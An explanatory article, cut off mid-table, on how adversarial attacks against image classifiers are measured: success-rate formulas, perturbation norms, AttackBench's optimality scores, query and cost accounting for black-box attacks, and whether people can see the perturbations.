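# How to compare adversarial attacks: measures beyond success rate

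## What does an attack's success rate measure, and what does it leave out?

An adversarial attack alters an input so that a trained machine-learning model gets it wrong, though a person would still give it the same label as before. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example and the change a perturbation. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks on computer vision, gives a typical example in which the image classifier VGG-19 labels a photograph "robin" with 98.23% confidence. An attack then changes each pixel value by at most 4 on a scale of 0 to 255. The picture looks the same to a person, but the classifier now gives it a wrong label.

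*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) collects more than one hundred attacks from a single family. Researchers mostly rank attacks by their success rate, which is the share of attacked inputs on which the attack achieves its goal. Some papers call it the fooling rate. Papers compute it in at least four ways, and the same experiment can produce a rate anywhere from 59 to 79 depending on the formula. Whichever formula a paper uses, the rate leaves out most of what an attack does.

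### Classifiers, gradients and access

An image classifier takes a picture's pixel values and returns one label from a fixed list. Nearly all the classifiers in this literature are neural networks, which are chains of layers. Each layer computes many weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and passes the results on. A neuron is the unit that computes one of these sums, and its activation is the value it outputs for a particular picture. The last layer outputs one raw score, called a logit, for each label, and the classifier returns the label with the highest logit.

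Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that is high when the model gives the correct label a low probability. It uses the gradient, a list of slopes that show how much the loss would rise or fall if each weight moved a little. An attacker can compute the same kind of slopes for the pixels, then change the pixels to increase the loss while keeping the weights fixed.

Gradients also help researchers see what a model responds to. A saliency map scores each input location by its estimated influence on the model's output. Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) produces a coarser heat map of the regions that raised one label's score. It weights the activations of a late layer by the gradient of that score and adds them up.

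What an attacker can do depends on access to the victim model, the model the attack is tested on. With white-box access, the attacker knows the architecture and weights and can compute gradients directly. With black-box access, the attacker can at most submit inputs and read the outputs. Wang and colleagues divide black-box attacks by the information they use. Score-based attacks use the logits, and decision-based attacks use only the label. Transfer-based attacks use no information from the victim. The attacker crafts adversarial examples on a surrogate, a model the attacker already has, and hopes that the victim makes the same mistake.

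Success also depends on the attacker's goal. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the wrong label the attacker chose. Guo and colleagues define a separate success rate for each goal. Suppose an attack makes a model misread 90 of 100 stop signs, but only 30 of them as the speed-limit sign the attacker chose. The untargeted success rate is then 90%, and the targeted rate is 30%.

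### The size of a change

A norm turns a perturbation into one number. The L0 norm is the number of values that changed. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value.

These norms can rank the same changes very differently. In a grey image of 100 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1, changing one pixel by 0.5 gives an L0 norm of 1, an L2 norm of 0.5 and an L-infinity norm of 0.5. Changing all 100 pixels by 0.05 gives an L0 norm of 100, the same L2 norm of 0.5, and an L-infinity norm of only 0.05. A cap of 0.1 on L-infinity would therefore allow only the second change, while a cap of 10 on L0 would allow only the first.

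The perturbation budget, usually written ε, is the largest perturbation an experiment allows, measured in a stated norm. Wang and colleagues set it to 16/255 in the L-infinity norm, so an attack may change each pixel value by at most 16 on a scale of 0 to 255.

### Six attacks that recur

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the simplest. It computes the gradient of the loss J once and moves every pixel value by ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

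x′ = x + ε · sign(∇J(x, y))

Here x is the original image, y its true label and x′ the altered image.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of the same kind. After each step, it brings the perturbation back within the budget if necessary. The extra steps greatly raise the success rate when the attacker can see the victim's gradients. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, FGSM made the network ResNet-50 misclassify 49.2% of the altered images, while I-FGSM, a ten-step relative of PGD, reached 99.6%. When the same images were tested on VGG-16, which the attacker had not seen, FGSM's success rate was 54.6% and I-FGSM's was 36.5%. A success rate therefore describes an attack on a particular victim, and changing the victim can reverse the ranking of two attacks.

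DeepFool treats the boundaries between labels as if they were flat near the input, steps towards the nearest one, and repeats until the label changes. The perturbation is usually small because the attack stops as soon as it crosses a boundary.

The Carlini-Wagner attack (CW) minimises ‖v‖ + c · g(x + v), where v is the perturbation added to the image x, c is a constant that sets the trade-off between the two terms, and g is a function that drops to zero or below once the attack has succeeded. One common choice for g compares the logit of the correct label with the highest logit among the wrong ones. CW is slow. In *Identification of Attack-Specific Signatures in Adversarial Examples*, Souri, Khorramshahi and colleagues (2021) ran the L2 version for 1,000 steps per image, compared with 100 for PGD and 50 for DeepFool.

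A universal perturbation is a single pattern that fools the model when added to most images. The original algorithm goes through a set of sample images, adds up the DeepFool perturbations for each, and regularly shrinks the sum to fit the budget. Attacking a new image then only requires adding the finished pattern to it.

An adversarial patch confines the change to a small area, and an attacker can print it and stick it on a real object. Souri and colleagues also required the patch to stay within an L-infinity budget, so across papers the term "patch" can cover both conspicuous stickers and faint squares.

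FGSM and PGD are fixed-budget attacks. The researcher sets a maximum perturbation size, ε, and the attack makes the error as large as it can within that limit. DeepFool and CW are minimum-norm attacks, which look for the smallest perturbation that succeeds. With no limit on size, a minimum-norm attack may succeed on almost every input, so its success rate means little unless the size of the perturbations is also reported. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) therefore count an input as a success only if the model gets it wrong and the perturbation is no larger than ε. They also warn that the resulting rate is highly sensitive to the choice of ε. In *Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label"*, Mopuri, Shaj and Babu (2020) controlled perturbation size less strictly. They held most of their attacks to an L-infinity budget of 10 but could not do so for DeepFool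 and CW, and for CW they chose a variant whose average perturbation was comparable to that of the other attacks.

### Four formulas under one name

Every definition of untargeted success compares labels before and after the attack, but the definitions differ in which inputs they count and what they divide by.

Wang and colleagues measure the share of altered inputs that the model misclassifies. Cinà and colleagues do the same, but add the condition on ε. *SoundBreak* (2026), which studies attacks on models that combine sound, images and text, measures the share of initially right answers that are wrong after the attack. Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025), in *SAIPAS*, use the same definition for attacks on radar image recognition. Mopuri and colleagues measure the share of all inputs whose label changed, whether the label was right or wrong. Sun and Sun (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks for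 Multi-view Deep Models*, subtract the model's accuracy under attack from its accuracy before, and call the difference the fooling rate.

An invented example shows how much these measures can differ. Before the attack, a model classifies 800 of 1,000 images correctly. The attack flips 600 of these to a wrong label. Of the 200 images that were already wrong, 120 change label, and 10 of those become correct. After the attack, the model is therefore right on 210 images (200 that stayed correct and 10 that became correct) and wrong on 790.

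| Definition | Calculation | Result | Result if the attack changes nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassified inputs over all inputs | 790 / 1,000 | 79% | 20% |
| Flips over initially correct inputs | 600 / 800 | 75% | 0% |
| Changed labels over all inputs | (600 + 120) / 1,000 | 72% | 0% |
| Drop in accuracy | 80% − 21% | 59 points | 0 points |

As the last column shows, an attack that does nothing counts as successful on a fifth of the images under the misclassification formula, because the model was already wrong on them. *SoundBreak* restricts the count to initially correct answers to keep the model's ordinary errors from inflating the rate. The label-change formula also credits the attack with 110 images that moved from one wrong label to another and 10 that it corrected. The accuracy drop subtracts those 10 corrections from the number of correct answers the attack made wrong, so it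 understates that number.

Published results show similar gaps. When Sun and Sun attacked one of their single-view classifiers with FGSM, its accuracy fell from 92.75% to 25.49%. They report a fooling rate of 67.26%. The misclassification formula gives 74.51% for the same run, and the flip formula gives at least 72.5%, or more if the attack caused any misclassified images to be classified correctly. All three figures are valid, but a reader who sees them in one table could mistake them for the results of three different attacks.

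The choice of measure can also change which attack ranks higher. Suppose a second attack on the same 1,000 images flips 595 correct answers, changes the label of only 20 wrong ones, and repairs none. It scores higher than the first attack on misclassification (79.5% against 79%) and accuracy drop (59.5 points against 59), but lower on flips (74.4% against 75%) and much lower on changed labels (61.5% against 72%).

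The formulas reflect an older disagreement about what an adversarial example is. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) set out three definitions in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*. In the first, the model's prediction on the altered input differs from its prediction on the original, which is what the label-change formula counts. In the second, the prediction on the altered input differs from the original's true label, as in the misclassification formula. In the third, it differs from the altered input's true label, which the alteration could in principle have changed. They point out that the three definitions nearly agree when the model is highly accurate and the perturbation is too small to change what the input shows.

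An easy fix is to test only on inputs that the model classifies correctly before the attack, because all four formulas then give the same number. Mopuri and colleagues did this with 10,000 images. But each victim model classifies different images correctly, so a comparison across victims needs either a shared set that all of them classify correctly or the raw counts. If a paper reports the accuracy before the attack, readers can at least convert between the misclassification rate and the accuracy drop, because the misclassification rate is higher by the share of inputs that the model got wrong before the attack.

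The choice of denominator also explains why two papers seem to contradict each other about robust accuracy, the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under attack at a stated budget. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) divides successes by all samples and describes the result as the same information as robust accuracy, from the attacker's side. *RobustBlack* (2024) prefers the success rate because robust accuracy depends on how good the model was before the attack. Each position makes sense for a different formula. Misclassified inputs divided by all inputs equals one minus robust accuracy, so it also depends on the model's accuracy before the attack. Only a rate over initially correct inputs excludes the errors the model made before the attack.

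Smaller choices in the calculation also affect the success rate. Lemeire and colleagues compute a flip rate for each type of military vehicle and then average the rates. Their dataset holds 1,164 images of one vehicle and 428 of another, so an image of the rarer vehicle can count well over twice as much in the average. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* proposes another rate that counts only the successes a detector misses. If the detector misses one altered image in ten, a success rate of 79% becomes 7.9%.

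### When old errors look like a finding

Errors that a model makes before any attack can distort conclusions about defences as well as rankings of attacks. The benchmark by Wang and colleagues includes a model trained on adversarial examples as a defence. Against it, I-FGSM scores 39.7%, FGSM 40.0% and a version with momentum 40.6%. Against the undefended VGG-16, the same three attacks score 36.5%, 54.6% and 57.9%. One plausible explanation is that the defended model was already wrong on nearly 40% of the images and the attacks added almost nothing. The three scores alone aren't enough to confirm this, but a reader who attributed all the errors to the attacks might badly misjudge the defence.

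The same doubt applies to the largest study directly on the limits of the success rate. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026) ran seven attacks on seven models with four sets of medical images and five L-infinity budgets, from 2/255 to 32/255. Across 3,500 combinations, the success rate had a correlation of 0.03 with the L2 size of the perturbation and −0.11 with structural similarity, a standard score for how alike two images are. The rate barely changed as the budget grew sixteenfold; for convolutional networks attacked through a surrogate, it stayed between 75.5% and 79.0%. Curl and colleagues conclude that success and perturbation size are quite different dimensions of an attack.

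That may be right, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. The models used weights from ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs, and nobody fine-tuned them on the medical images. The success rate counted every misclassified image, and the paper doesn't report the models' accuracy before the attack. A model that guessed at random among the nine tissue types in one of the datasets would be wrong on about 89% of the images with no attack at all. If most of the errors were there from the start, the rate would stay flat at any budget. The attacks did have some effect, since white-box attacks on the convolutional networks scored about 93% to 94%, well above the transferred ones. But we don't know how many of the errors in either figure the attacks caused, so the flat curves don't prove that size is irrelevant to success.

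### What no version of the rate contains

The case for further measures follows from the formulas and does not depend on that correlation. Each formula computes a share, or a difference of shares, from labels, so it leaves out anything about an attack that does not show up in those labels. Two attacks can both stay within the budget, which caps the size of the change, but differ in how much of it they use and in whether a person would notice the change. One may need a single gradient and the other thousands of queries (forward or backward passes through the victim model).

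The errors themselves can differ too. Mopuri and colleagues show a picture of a mixing bowl that the classifier GoogLeNet labels correctly. After DeepFool the label is "eggnog", which at least tends to come in a bowl. Among the labels that other attacks produce is "viaduct". Each counts as one success. An error may also vanish when someone compresses the image or passes it to another model, or it may persist, and a rate from one test on one victim cannot distinguish the two. (For language models, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many comparisons of success rates are not valid even as comparisons of success.)

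Success rate also leaves out what an attack does inside the network. Two attacks can produce the same wrong label on the same image while disturbing different layers, acting through different neurons, or exploiting different parts of the image. Souri and colleagues found that attacks do differ in the parts of the network and the image they affect, and in 2021 they proposed comparing new attacks by the "deeper downstream effects they have on victims" as well as by success rate. This takes more work than counting labels, because the evaluator has to record which of the victim model's filters, and which regions of the image, contribute to the error.

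## How much must the attack change the input, and how much computing does it take?

An evaluator can learn more by recording how much each input had to change before the victim model's label flipped. Two attacks may both fool a model on every image, while one needs changes twice as large. But researchers report size differently for two families of attack. For fixed-budget attacks such as PGD, they usually give the success rate at one budget, such as 8/255. For minimum-norm attacks such as DeepFool, they usually give the mean or median perturbation size. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony et al., AAAI 2025) points out that the two families can't be compared directly from these figures.

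An invented example shows why. Attacks A and B try to fool a model on four images that it initially classifies correctly. The table gives the smallest perturbation, in arbitrary units, with which each attack succeeds on each image.

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Attack B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

At a budget of 2, B fools three of the four images (75%) and A fools two (50%). A does better at a budget of 1, where it fools 50% and B fools none, and at a budget of 3, where it fools 100% and B fools 75%. Both attacks have a median perturbation of 2 (A's lies halfway between 1 and 3), so they tie on that measure. Each figure is correct but describes only one point in a comparison that changes with the budget.

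### The robustness evaluation curve

A robustness evaluation curve plots robust accuracy, written ρ(ε), at every budget ε. Under attack A, the model's accuracy stays at 100% until the budget reaches 1, then drops to 50%, and reaches zero at 3. Under attack B, it stays at 100% until 2, then drops to 25%, and reaches zero at 4. An evaluator who has the smallest successful perturbation for each image can draw the whole curve without running the attack again.

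The area under the curve turns it into one number:

AUREC(ε₀) = ∫ ρ(ε) dε, from ε = 0 to ε = ε₀

A smaller area means a stronger attack, because accuracy falls at smaller perturbations. If the model classifies every original image correctly and the integral covers the whole curve, the area equals the average perturbation size. This average is 2 for A and 2.5 for B, so A is the stronger attack overall. A needs one unit less than B on three of the images and one unit more on the other.

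The area also depends on the model's starting accuracy. If a model gets only 60% of images right before the attack, its curve starts lower, so every attack on it leaves a smaller area. Cinà and colleagues therefore warn in *Evaluating the Evaluators* against comparing areas across models with different starting accuracy.

### How AttackBench runs an attack

In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà and colleagues say they built AttackBench because researchers test attacks on different models with different measures, public libraries rewrite attacks without checking them against the original code, and some attacks get far more computing than others. These faults may harm people who rely on a defence, since a weak attack, or a weak copy of a strong one, can make a model look robust.

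AttackBench wraps the victim model in code that counts queries. Each forward pass, which computes the model's outputs, and each backward pass, which computes the gradient, counts as one query. This is fairer than counting an attack's steps, because many attacks make one forward and one backward pass per step, but others make additional queries when they restart several times or search for good settings as they run.

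Every attack gets at most 2,000 passes per image, which is enough for 1,000 ordinary steps. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) enforce this limit without changing the attack's code, as they explain in the first version of the paper. Once an attack has used up its passes, the wrapper returns the correct label for every forward pass and a gradient of zero for every backward pass, so the attack keeps running but can't make any more progress.

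The wrapper also saves the smallest successful perturbation the attack found during its run. Many implementations return the last image they produced, even if an earlier one was better, and AttackBench does not penalize them for this.

Fixed-budget attacks don't look for the smallest perturbation themselves, so AttackBench searches for it. It runs the attack at a starting budget, then doubles the budget if the attack fails or halves it if the attack succeeds. Once it has one budget that works and one that doesn't, it repeatedly halves the gap between them. The search has ten rounds, and all ten must fit within the 2,000 passes. This puts fixed-budget attacks at a disadvantage, because they get about 200 passes per round while a minimum-norm attack can use all 2,000 on a single search.

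### Local and global optimality

AttackBench compares each attack with the empirical best attack, a hypothetical attack that uses the smallest perturbation any tested attack found for each image. In the example with four images, its distances are 1, 1, 2 and 3. The smallest budget at which it fools the model on every image is therefore 3, and this becomes ε₀, the upper limit of the integral.

The local optimality of an attack on one victim model is then:

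(ρ · ε₀ − AUREC of the attack) / (ρ · ε₀ − AUREC of the best attack)

ρ is the model's accuracy before the attack. (The AAAI paper prints ρ(ε₀) in the formula, but its text makes clear that this is the starting accuracy.) The product ρ · ε₀ is the area that would remain if an attack never succeeded within ε₀. The formula therefore divides the area the attack removed by the area the best attack removed. An attack scores 1 if it matches the best attack and 0 if it removes nothing.

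In the example, ρ · ε₀ is 3 and the best attack leaves an area of 1.75, so it removes 1.25. Attack A leaves 2, so it removes 1 and scores 1 / 1.25 = 0.8. Attack B needs a perturbation of 4 on the last image, but that image adds only 3 to the sum because the integral stops at 3. B leaves 2.25, so it removes 0.75 and scores 0.75 / 1.25 = 0.6. Global optimality is the average of an attack's local scores over all the victim models.

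"Best" here means the best of the attacks tested. Suppose we add an attack C that needs 1, 1, 1 and 2. The best attack now succeeds on every image at a budget of 2, so ε₀ drops to 2. A's score falls from 0.8 to 0.67, and B's falls from 0.6 to 0, though neither attack has changed. AttackBench therefore recalculates all the old scores from stored results whenever a new attack is added, so a score copied from an older leaderboard may be out of date.

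AttackBench's pool of attacks is also limited to those that use gradients. Cinà and colleagues deliberately included one victim model whose defence hides its gradients, and they note that this model is not robust against gradient-free attacks. The smallest perturbations that fool it are therefore probably smaller than AttackBench's best attack suggests.

### What the benchmark found

Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks. Five of the target models were trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and four on ImageNet. They report 815 configurations in total, but their counts for the two datasets, 510 and 140, add up to only 650.

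The leaders depend on the norm. The benchmark adds the L1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute changes to all the values.

| Norm | Leader on CIFAR-10 | Global optimality | Leader on ImageNet | Global optimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | σ-zero | 98.4% | σ-zero | 99.8% |
| L1 | PDPGD | 93.2% | APGD | 98.0% |
| L2 | DDN and APGD | 92.9% | DDN | 98.6% |
| L-infinity | APGDt | 97.6% | APGDt | 99.2% |

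APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, and APGDt aims it at several wrong labels in turn and keeps the best result. Both are fixed-budget attacks, so they reached these ranks despite the ten-round search. The other three are minimum-norm attacks. No attack scored 100%, so even the top-ranked attacks missed some smaller perturbations that another attack found. An evaluator who wants the tightest estimate of a model's robustness should therefore run several attacks.

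The success rate would have been a poor guide to this ranking. The next table shows L-infinity results on CIFAR-10 for APGDt and four attacks from the previous section. Each of the last three rows shows the weakest implementation of its attack.

| Attack | Success with no size limit | Global optimality | Passes per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGDt | 100% | 97.6% | 1,213 |
| PGD | 100% | 93.2% | 1,990 |
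| FGSM | 97.6% | 62.9% | 60 |
| CW | 86.2% | 62.5% | 1,961 |
| DeepFool | 98.3% | 46.8% | 257 |

DeepFool succeeds on more images than CW and uses about an eighth as many passes, but its perturbations are further from the best ones found. FGSM's optimality is more than five points below PGD's on both datasets' leaderboards, yet its success rate here is only 2.4 points lower. A low success rate in this table is mostly a sign that something has gone wrong.

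### One name, several attacks

Implementations of the same attack can give very different results. On CIFAR-10 with the L1 norm, the original APGD code had a global optimality of 90.9%, while the version in the ART library had about 26%. Their success rates were 100% and 98.8%, so a reader who saw only those would have missed the difference.

When Cinà and colleagues read the code, they found that ART starts the attack from five random points by default, while the original starts from one. The extra starts use up passes at each budget, and the attack reaches the cap before it has tried smaller budgets. With a higher cap, ART's version might do much better. AttackBench leaves nearly all settings at their defaults, so it ranks pieces of code as a user would find them and doesn't isolate the quality of the underlying method. (CW was an exception. Its usual 10,000 steps didn't fit under the cap,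 so the researchers shortened it.)

A library's version of an attack can score higher than the original code. On ImageNet, the AdvLib library's version of APGD scored 95.9% with the L2 norm and 97% with L-infinity, while the original code scored 36.2% and 39.1%. The two versions maximise different losses by default.

Some code also failed outright. The AAAI paper announces five programming errors but describes only three, and Cinà and colleagues list all five in the 2024 version:

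- The original code for the Brendel-Bethge attack crashes if its starting images don't all fool the model.
- DeepFool in the library TorchAttacks crashes on a batch in which a label equals the number of classes.
- The attack FAB in TorchAttacks crashes with the L1 norm because nobody wrote the code for that case.
- JSMA in ART has no untargeted version.
- FMN in the library Foolbox crashes with the L0 norm when it tries to bring a perturbation back within its limits.

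The JSMA entry looks more like a missing feature than a mistake, but it would still stop an evaluator who needed an untargeted attack.

### The average over victims hides large swings

A global score can hide how much an attack's performance depends on the model it attacks. The 2024 version gives separate results for each CIFAR-10 model under the L1 norm. An attack called ALMA had a local optimality of 97% on the undefended model, level with the best, but only 17% on the model that hides its gradients. AdvLib's version of FAB dropped from 83% to 2%. ALMA still fooled both models on every image and FAB did so on at least 95%, so the success rate again did not show this difference.

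A few entries in these tables are hard to believe. For example, TorchAttacks' FAB has a local optimality of 61% on the undefended model, although it succeeded on only 5% of the images. Its L1 code crashes, which may explain the 61%. The swings for ALMA and AdvLib's FAB don't depend on that entry.

### Counting passes or counting seconds

Finding small perturbations may take a lot of computing, and how much depends on whether one counts passes or seconds. On one robust CIFAR-10 model under the L1 norm, the original code for APGDt made fewer passes per image than PDPGD (1,405 versus 1,996) but took longer (861 seconds versus 280). AdvLib's version of APGDt made 1,294 passes, took 191 seconds, and came within a point of the original's optimality.

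Much of this gap comes from the way libraries handle batches, the groups of images that a processor works on together. The search for the smallest budget soon requires a different budget for each image, and only AdvLib allows this within a batch. Cinà and colleagues also ran the leading L-infinity attacks one image at a time. APGDt was then the fastest of the five, at 8.8 seconds, and PDPGD was the slowest, at 12.4. In batches of 128, PGD and PDPGD had taken less than half as long as APGDt.

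The number of forward and backward passes through the model is a better basis for comparing results from different laboratories than runtime, which depends on the machine. The count only approximates the computing used, because a backward pass usually takes more work than a forward one and an attack may also do computing outside the model. A paper can easily report both passes and runtime, along with the hardware and batch size.

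The total amount of computing may also not show when extra computing stops helping. *Less is More?* (Melis, Scionis and colleagues, 2025) analyzed the separate attacks in AutoAttack, a standard test that runs four attacks in sequence, each only on the images that the earlier ones failed to fool. It used 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and an L-infinity budget of 8/255. The table shows results for two of the four models attacked, with the average number of passes per image.

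| Attacks run so far | Robust model: success | Passes | Model that hides its gradients: success | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD | 28.6% | 196 | 64.3% | 142 |
| + targeted APGD | 32.2% | 1,440 | 75.6% | 629 |
| + FAB | 32.2% | 3,290 | 75.6% | 1,267 |
| + Square | 32.2% | 6,683 | 86.5% | 1,818 |

On the robust model, the last two attacks more than quadrupled the computation but didn't fool the model on any more images. The Square attack changes random squares of the image and needs no gradient. On the model that hides its gradients, it raised success by 10.9 points and took about 550 extra passes.

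Melis and colleagues conclude that the full sequence isn't worth the computation for standard robust models. But an evaluator may not know in advance whether a defence hides its gradients, and Square is worth running to find out. There is less reason to run FAB, which added at most 0.1 points on any of the four models.

### When some queries cost more than others

A black-box attacker can't compute gradients through the victim model, so only forward passes count as queries. To compare black-box attacks, the evaluator can fix the perturbation budget and plot the share of inputs fooled against the number of queries. The curves for two attacks can cross, so the one that is ahead after 500 queries may be behind after 5,000. The average number of queries per success is less informative, because an attack can lower its average by stopping early on difficult inputs.

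Papers on decision-based attacks, which see only the victim's label, often turn this around and report how many queries an attack needs to reach a given distance. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) argue in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* that a plain count is incomplete. They have in mind systems that filter bad content. Someone who tries to get a forbidden image past a social network's filter can upload harmless pictures almost for free, but each upload that the filter flags may lead to a suspended account. They propose this cost:

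cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged

Q_total is the number of queries, Q_flagged is the number the system flags, c₀ is the basic price of a query, and c_flagged is the extra price of a flagged query, which is much higher than c₀.

The prices can decide which attack ranks better. In a made-up example, one attack makes 1,000 queries, of which the filter flags 500, and another makes 10,000, of which it flags 200. If c₀ is 1 and c_flagged is 10, the first attack costs 6,000 and the second costs 12,000. If c_flagged is 100 instead, the first costs 51,000 and the second is cheaper at 30,000. The two cost the same when c_flagged is 30.

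Debenedetti and colleagues measured both counts for existing attacks on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. ImageNet has no forbidden content, so they treated a query as flagged if the model still gave the image its original label. These are the median numbers of queries that each attack needed to reach a median L2 distance of 10:

| Attack | Flagged queries | All queries | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
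| HopSkipJump | 953 | 1,752 | 54% |
| Sign-OPT | 1,528 | 2,873 | 53% |
| Boundary | 3,843 | 4,555 | 84% |
| OPT | 4,975 | 9,731 | 51% |

The four attacks rank in the same order by total queries and by flagged queries, but the gaps between them differ. OPT makes more than twice as many queries as Boundary but only about 30% more flagged queries.

The order does change once somebody designs an attack to avoid alarms. Many of these attacks repeatedly use binary search to measure the distance from the image to the boundary between labels along some direction, and about half of those queries land on the flagged side. An attacker could instead start beyond the boundary, where queries trigger no alarm, and step back towards the image until the first flagged query. With 1,024 possible positions, binary search takes 10 queries and triggers about five alarms, while stepping takes up to 1,024 queries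 but triggers only one.

OPT uses 98% of its queries to measure distances, so it can benefit greatly from this approach. HopSkipJump uses 93% of its queries for single checks of whether a point fools the model, and an attacker can't make those any stealthier. With this approach, OPT triggers fewer alarms than Sign-OPT or HopSkipJump, even though both make fewer queries in total.

The stealthiest L2 attack that Debenedetti and colleagues built reduces flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8 but multiplies harmless ones by 350 to 1,400. They estimate that this is worthwhile only if a flagged query is about 1,000 times as bad for the attacker as a harmless one. Their L-infinity attack offers a much better trade-off, with less than half as many flagged queries as the attack it builds on and two to three times as many harmless ones. Since the relative harm of a flagged query varies between systems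 and is hard to estimate, they recommend that papers report both counts and let readers weight them.

### 576 attacks and no single winner

AttackBench keeps perturbation size and computing cost apart. Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues, in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, add them together:

budget = size of the perturbation + θ · computing time

The number θ sets how much the attacker cares about time. When θ is 0, only the perturbation's size matters, as in most studies. The researchers tried values up to 2. Their time measurements depend on their hardware, but they built all the attacks in one framework, so differences between libraries didn't distort the runtimes as they did in AttackBench.

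They also broke well-known attacks into interchangeable parts and recombined them in every possible way. Each attack uses one of four losses, one of three rules for weighting the gradient, one of three norms and one of four optimisers (methods for choosing each step). A random starting point and a mathematical substitution from CW that keeps pixel values valid are each optional. That gives 4 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 576 attacks, of which 568 were new.

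The Pareto Ensemble Attack serves as a yardstick. At each budget, it uses the results of the attack that leaves the model least accurate. An attack's score is the area between its own accuracy curve and the Pareto Ensemble Attack's. AttackBench's best attack is a slightly more demanding yardstick, because it uses the most effective attack for each image. Suppose that, at a given budget, one attack fools a model on the first two of four images and another fools it on the other two. The Pareto Ensemble Attack then has two successes, while AttackBench's best attack has four.

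Sheatsley and colleagues first tried a more traditional measure, the budget an attack needs to push a model's accuracy below 1%. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, DeepFool and FAB never pushed accuracy that low, so this measure ranked them with the failures, even though their curves showed that both cut accuracy steeply with hardly any perturbation. Some of the new combinations needed smaller budgets than the known attacks. The best new L2 attack reached 1% with half of CW's budget, while the best new L-infinity attack needed only 8% less than the strongest known one.

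They then ranked all 576 attacks by area on seven datasets, including images, network traffic, phishing websites and malware. No attack was best at every budget. Rankings for L-infinity carried over almost perfectly from MNIST to a similar set of clothing pictures, and from one set of network traffic to another. Rankings from CIFAR-10 did not carry over to any of the other datasets. Giving weight to computing time substantially changed the L0 rankings but left the L-infinity rankings almost unchanged.

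An attack's rank also depended on how the victim was trained. The researchers compared ordinary models with robust models trained on PGD's adversarial examples. On MNIST, with the L2 norm and no weight on time, the ten best attacks against the ordinary model had a median rank of 445 out of 576 against the robust one. Many of the L2 attacks had similar curves, so small differences in area could move an attack many places. But ten attacks picked at random would have a median rank of around 288, so these ten did much worse than chance. An evaluator who chose an attack because it worked best on an ordinary model could have tested a robust model with one of the weaker attacks.

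## Can people see the change?

Researchers limit the size of a perturbation mainly so that people won't notice it. But a small norm doesn't guarantee that a change is hard to see. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) looked at 32 papers and found that 27 used a norm on pixel values in their attacks. About half of the 27 did so because other papers had, and a fifth assumed without evidence that the norm matched what people see.

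### Equal norms can look different

Sen and colleagues tested this assumption with volunteers recruited online. Each participant started with a photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat and pressed a key to strengthen a perturbation until the picture looked just noticeably different. The researchers kept the 42 of 68 participants who passed all four attention checks.

Two of the perturbations each changed 288 red values in the picture of the cat. One scattered the changes at random, and the other placed them around the cat's eyes. Each key press moved every chosen value by one unit on the scale of 0 to 255. After *a* presses, both perturbations had the same L0 norm (288), L2 norm (*a*·√288) and L-infinity norm (*a*). But the median participant noticed the change around the eyes at 37 presses and the scattered change at 62.

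The mismatch can be much larger. On the macaw, participants noticed a PGD perturbation at a median L2 norm of about 1,049, but when the perturbation moved every value in the picture by the same amount, they noticed it only at about 4,402. Of the measures studied, the 3-norm (the cube root of the summed cubes of the changes) fit the participants' answers best, but still not well. The study used only three photographs, and participants could go back to the original at any time, which an ordinary viewer can't do.

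Norms can also exaggerate a change. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out that slightly rotating or shifting a picture barely changes how it looks to a person but can produce a large norm, because many pixel values change. The L1 norm also doesn't fully match people's judgments of similarity. Twenty participants in *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) picked the five images closest to a source image, and on average their picks differed from the L1 ranking by more than one image.

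### PSNR and SSIM

Many papers add a score from the field of image quality. The most common is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which starts from the mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared changes to all N values in the image:

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / MSE)

The unit is the decibel, and a higher score means that the two images are closer. Since the L2 norm is the square root of the summed squares, the MSE equals L2² / N, and the formula becomes:

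PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² · N) − 20 · log₁₀(L2)

For images of one size, N is fixed, so PSNR depends only on the L2 norm. Doubling the L2 norm lowers PSNR by about 6 decibels. Reporting both therefore gives the same measurement on two scales, and PSNR can't distinguish the two perturbations of the cat any better than L2 can.

The structural similarity index (SSIM) does contain new information. It compares small windows of the two images and averages the results. For one window, the formula is:

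SSIM = [(2·m·m′ + C₁) · (2·c + C₂)] / [(m² + m′² + C₁) · (v + v′ + C₂)]

Here m and m′ are the average brightness of the window before and after the change, v and v′ are the variances (how much the pixels differ from that average), and c is the covariance, which is high when both versions are bright and dark in the same places. The constants C₁ and C₂, usually 6.5 and 58.5 for pixel values from 0 to 255, keep the result stable when the other terms are near zero. The result is 1 when the two windows are identical.

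An invented example with windows of four pixels shows the difference. Every change moves each pixel by 10.

| Original | Altered | L2 | PSNR | SSIM |
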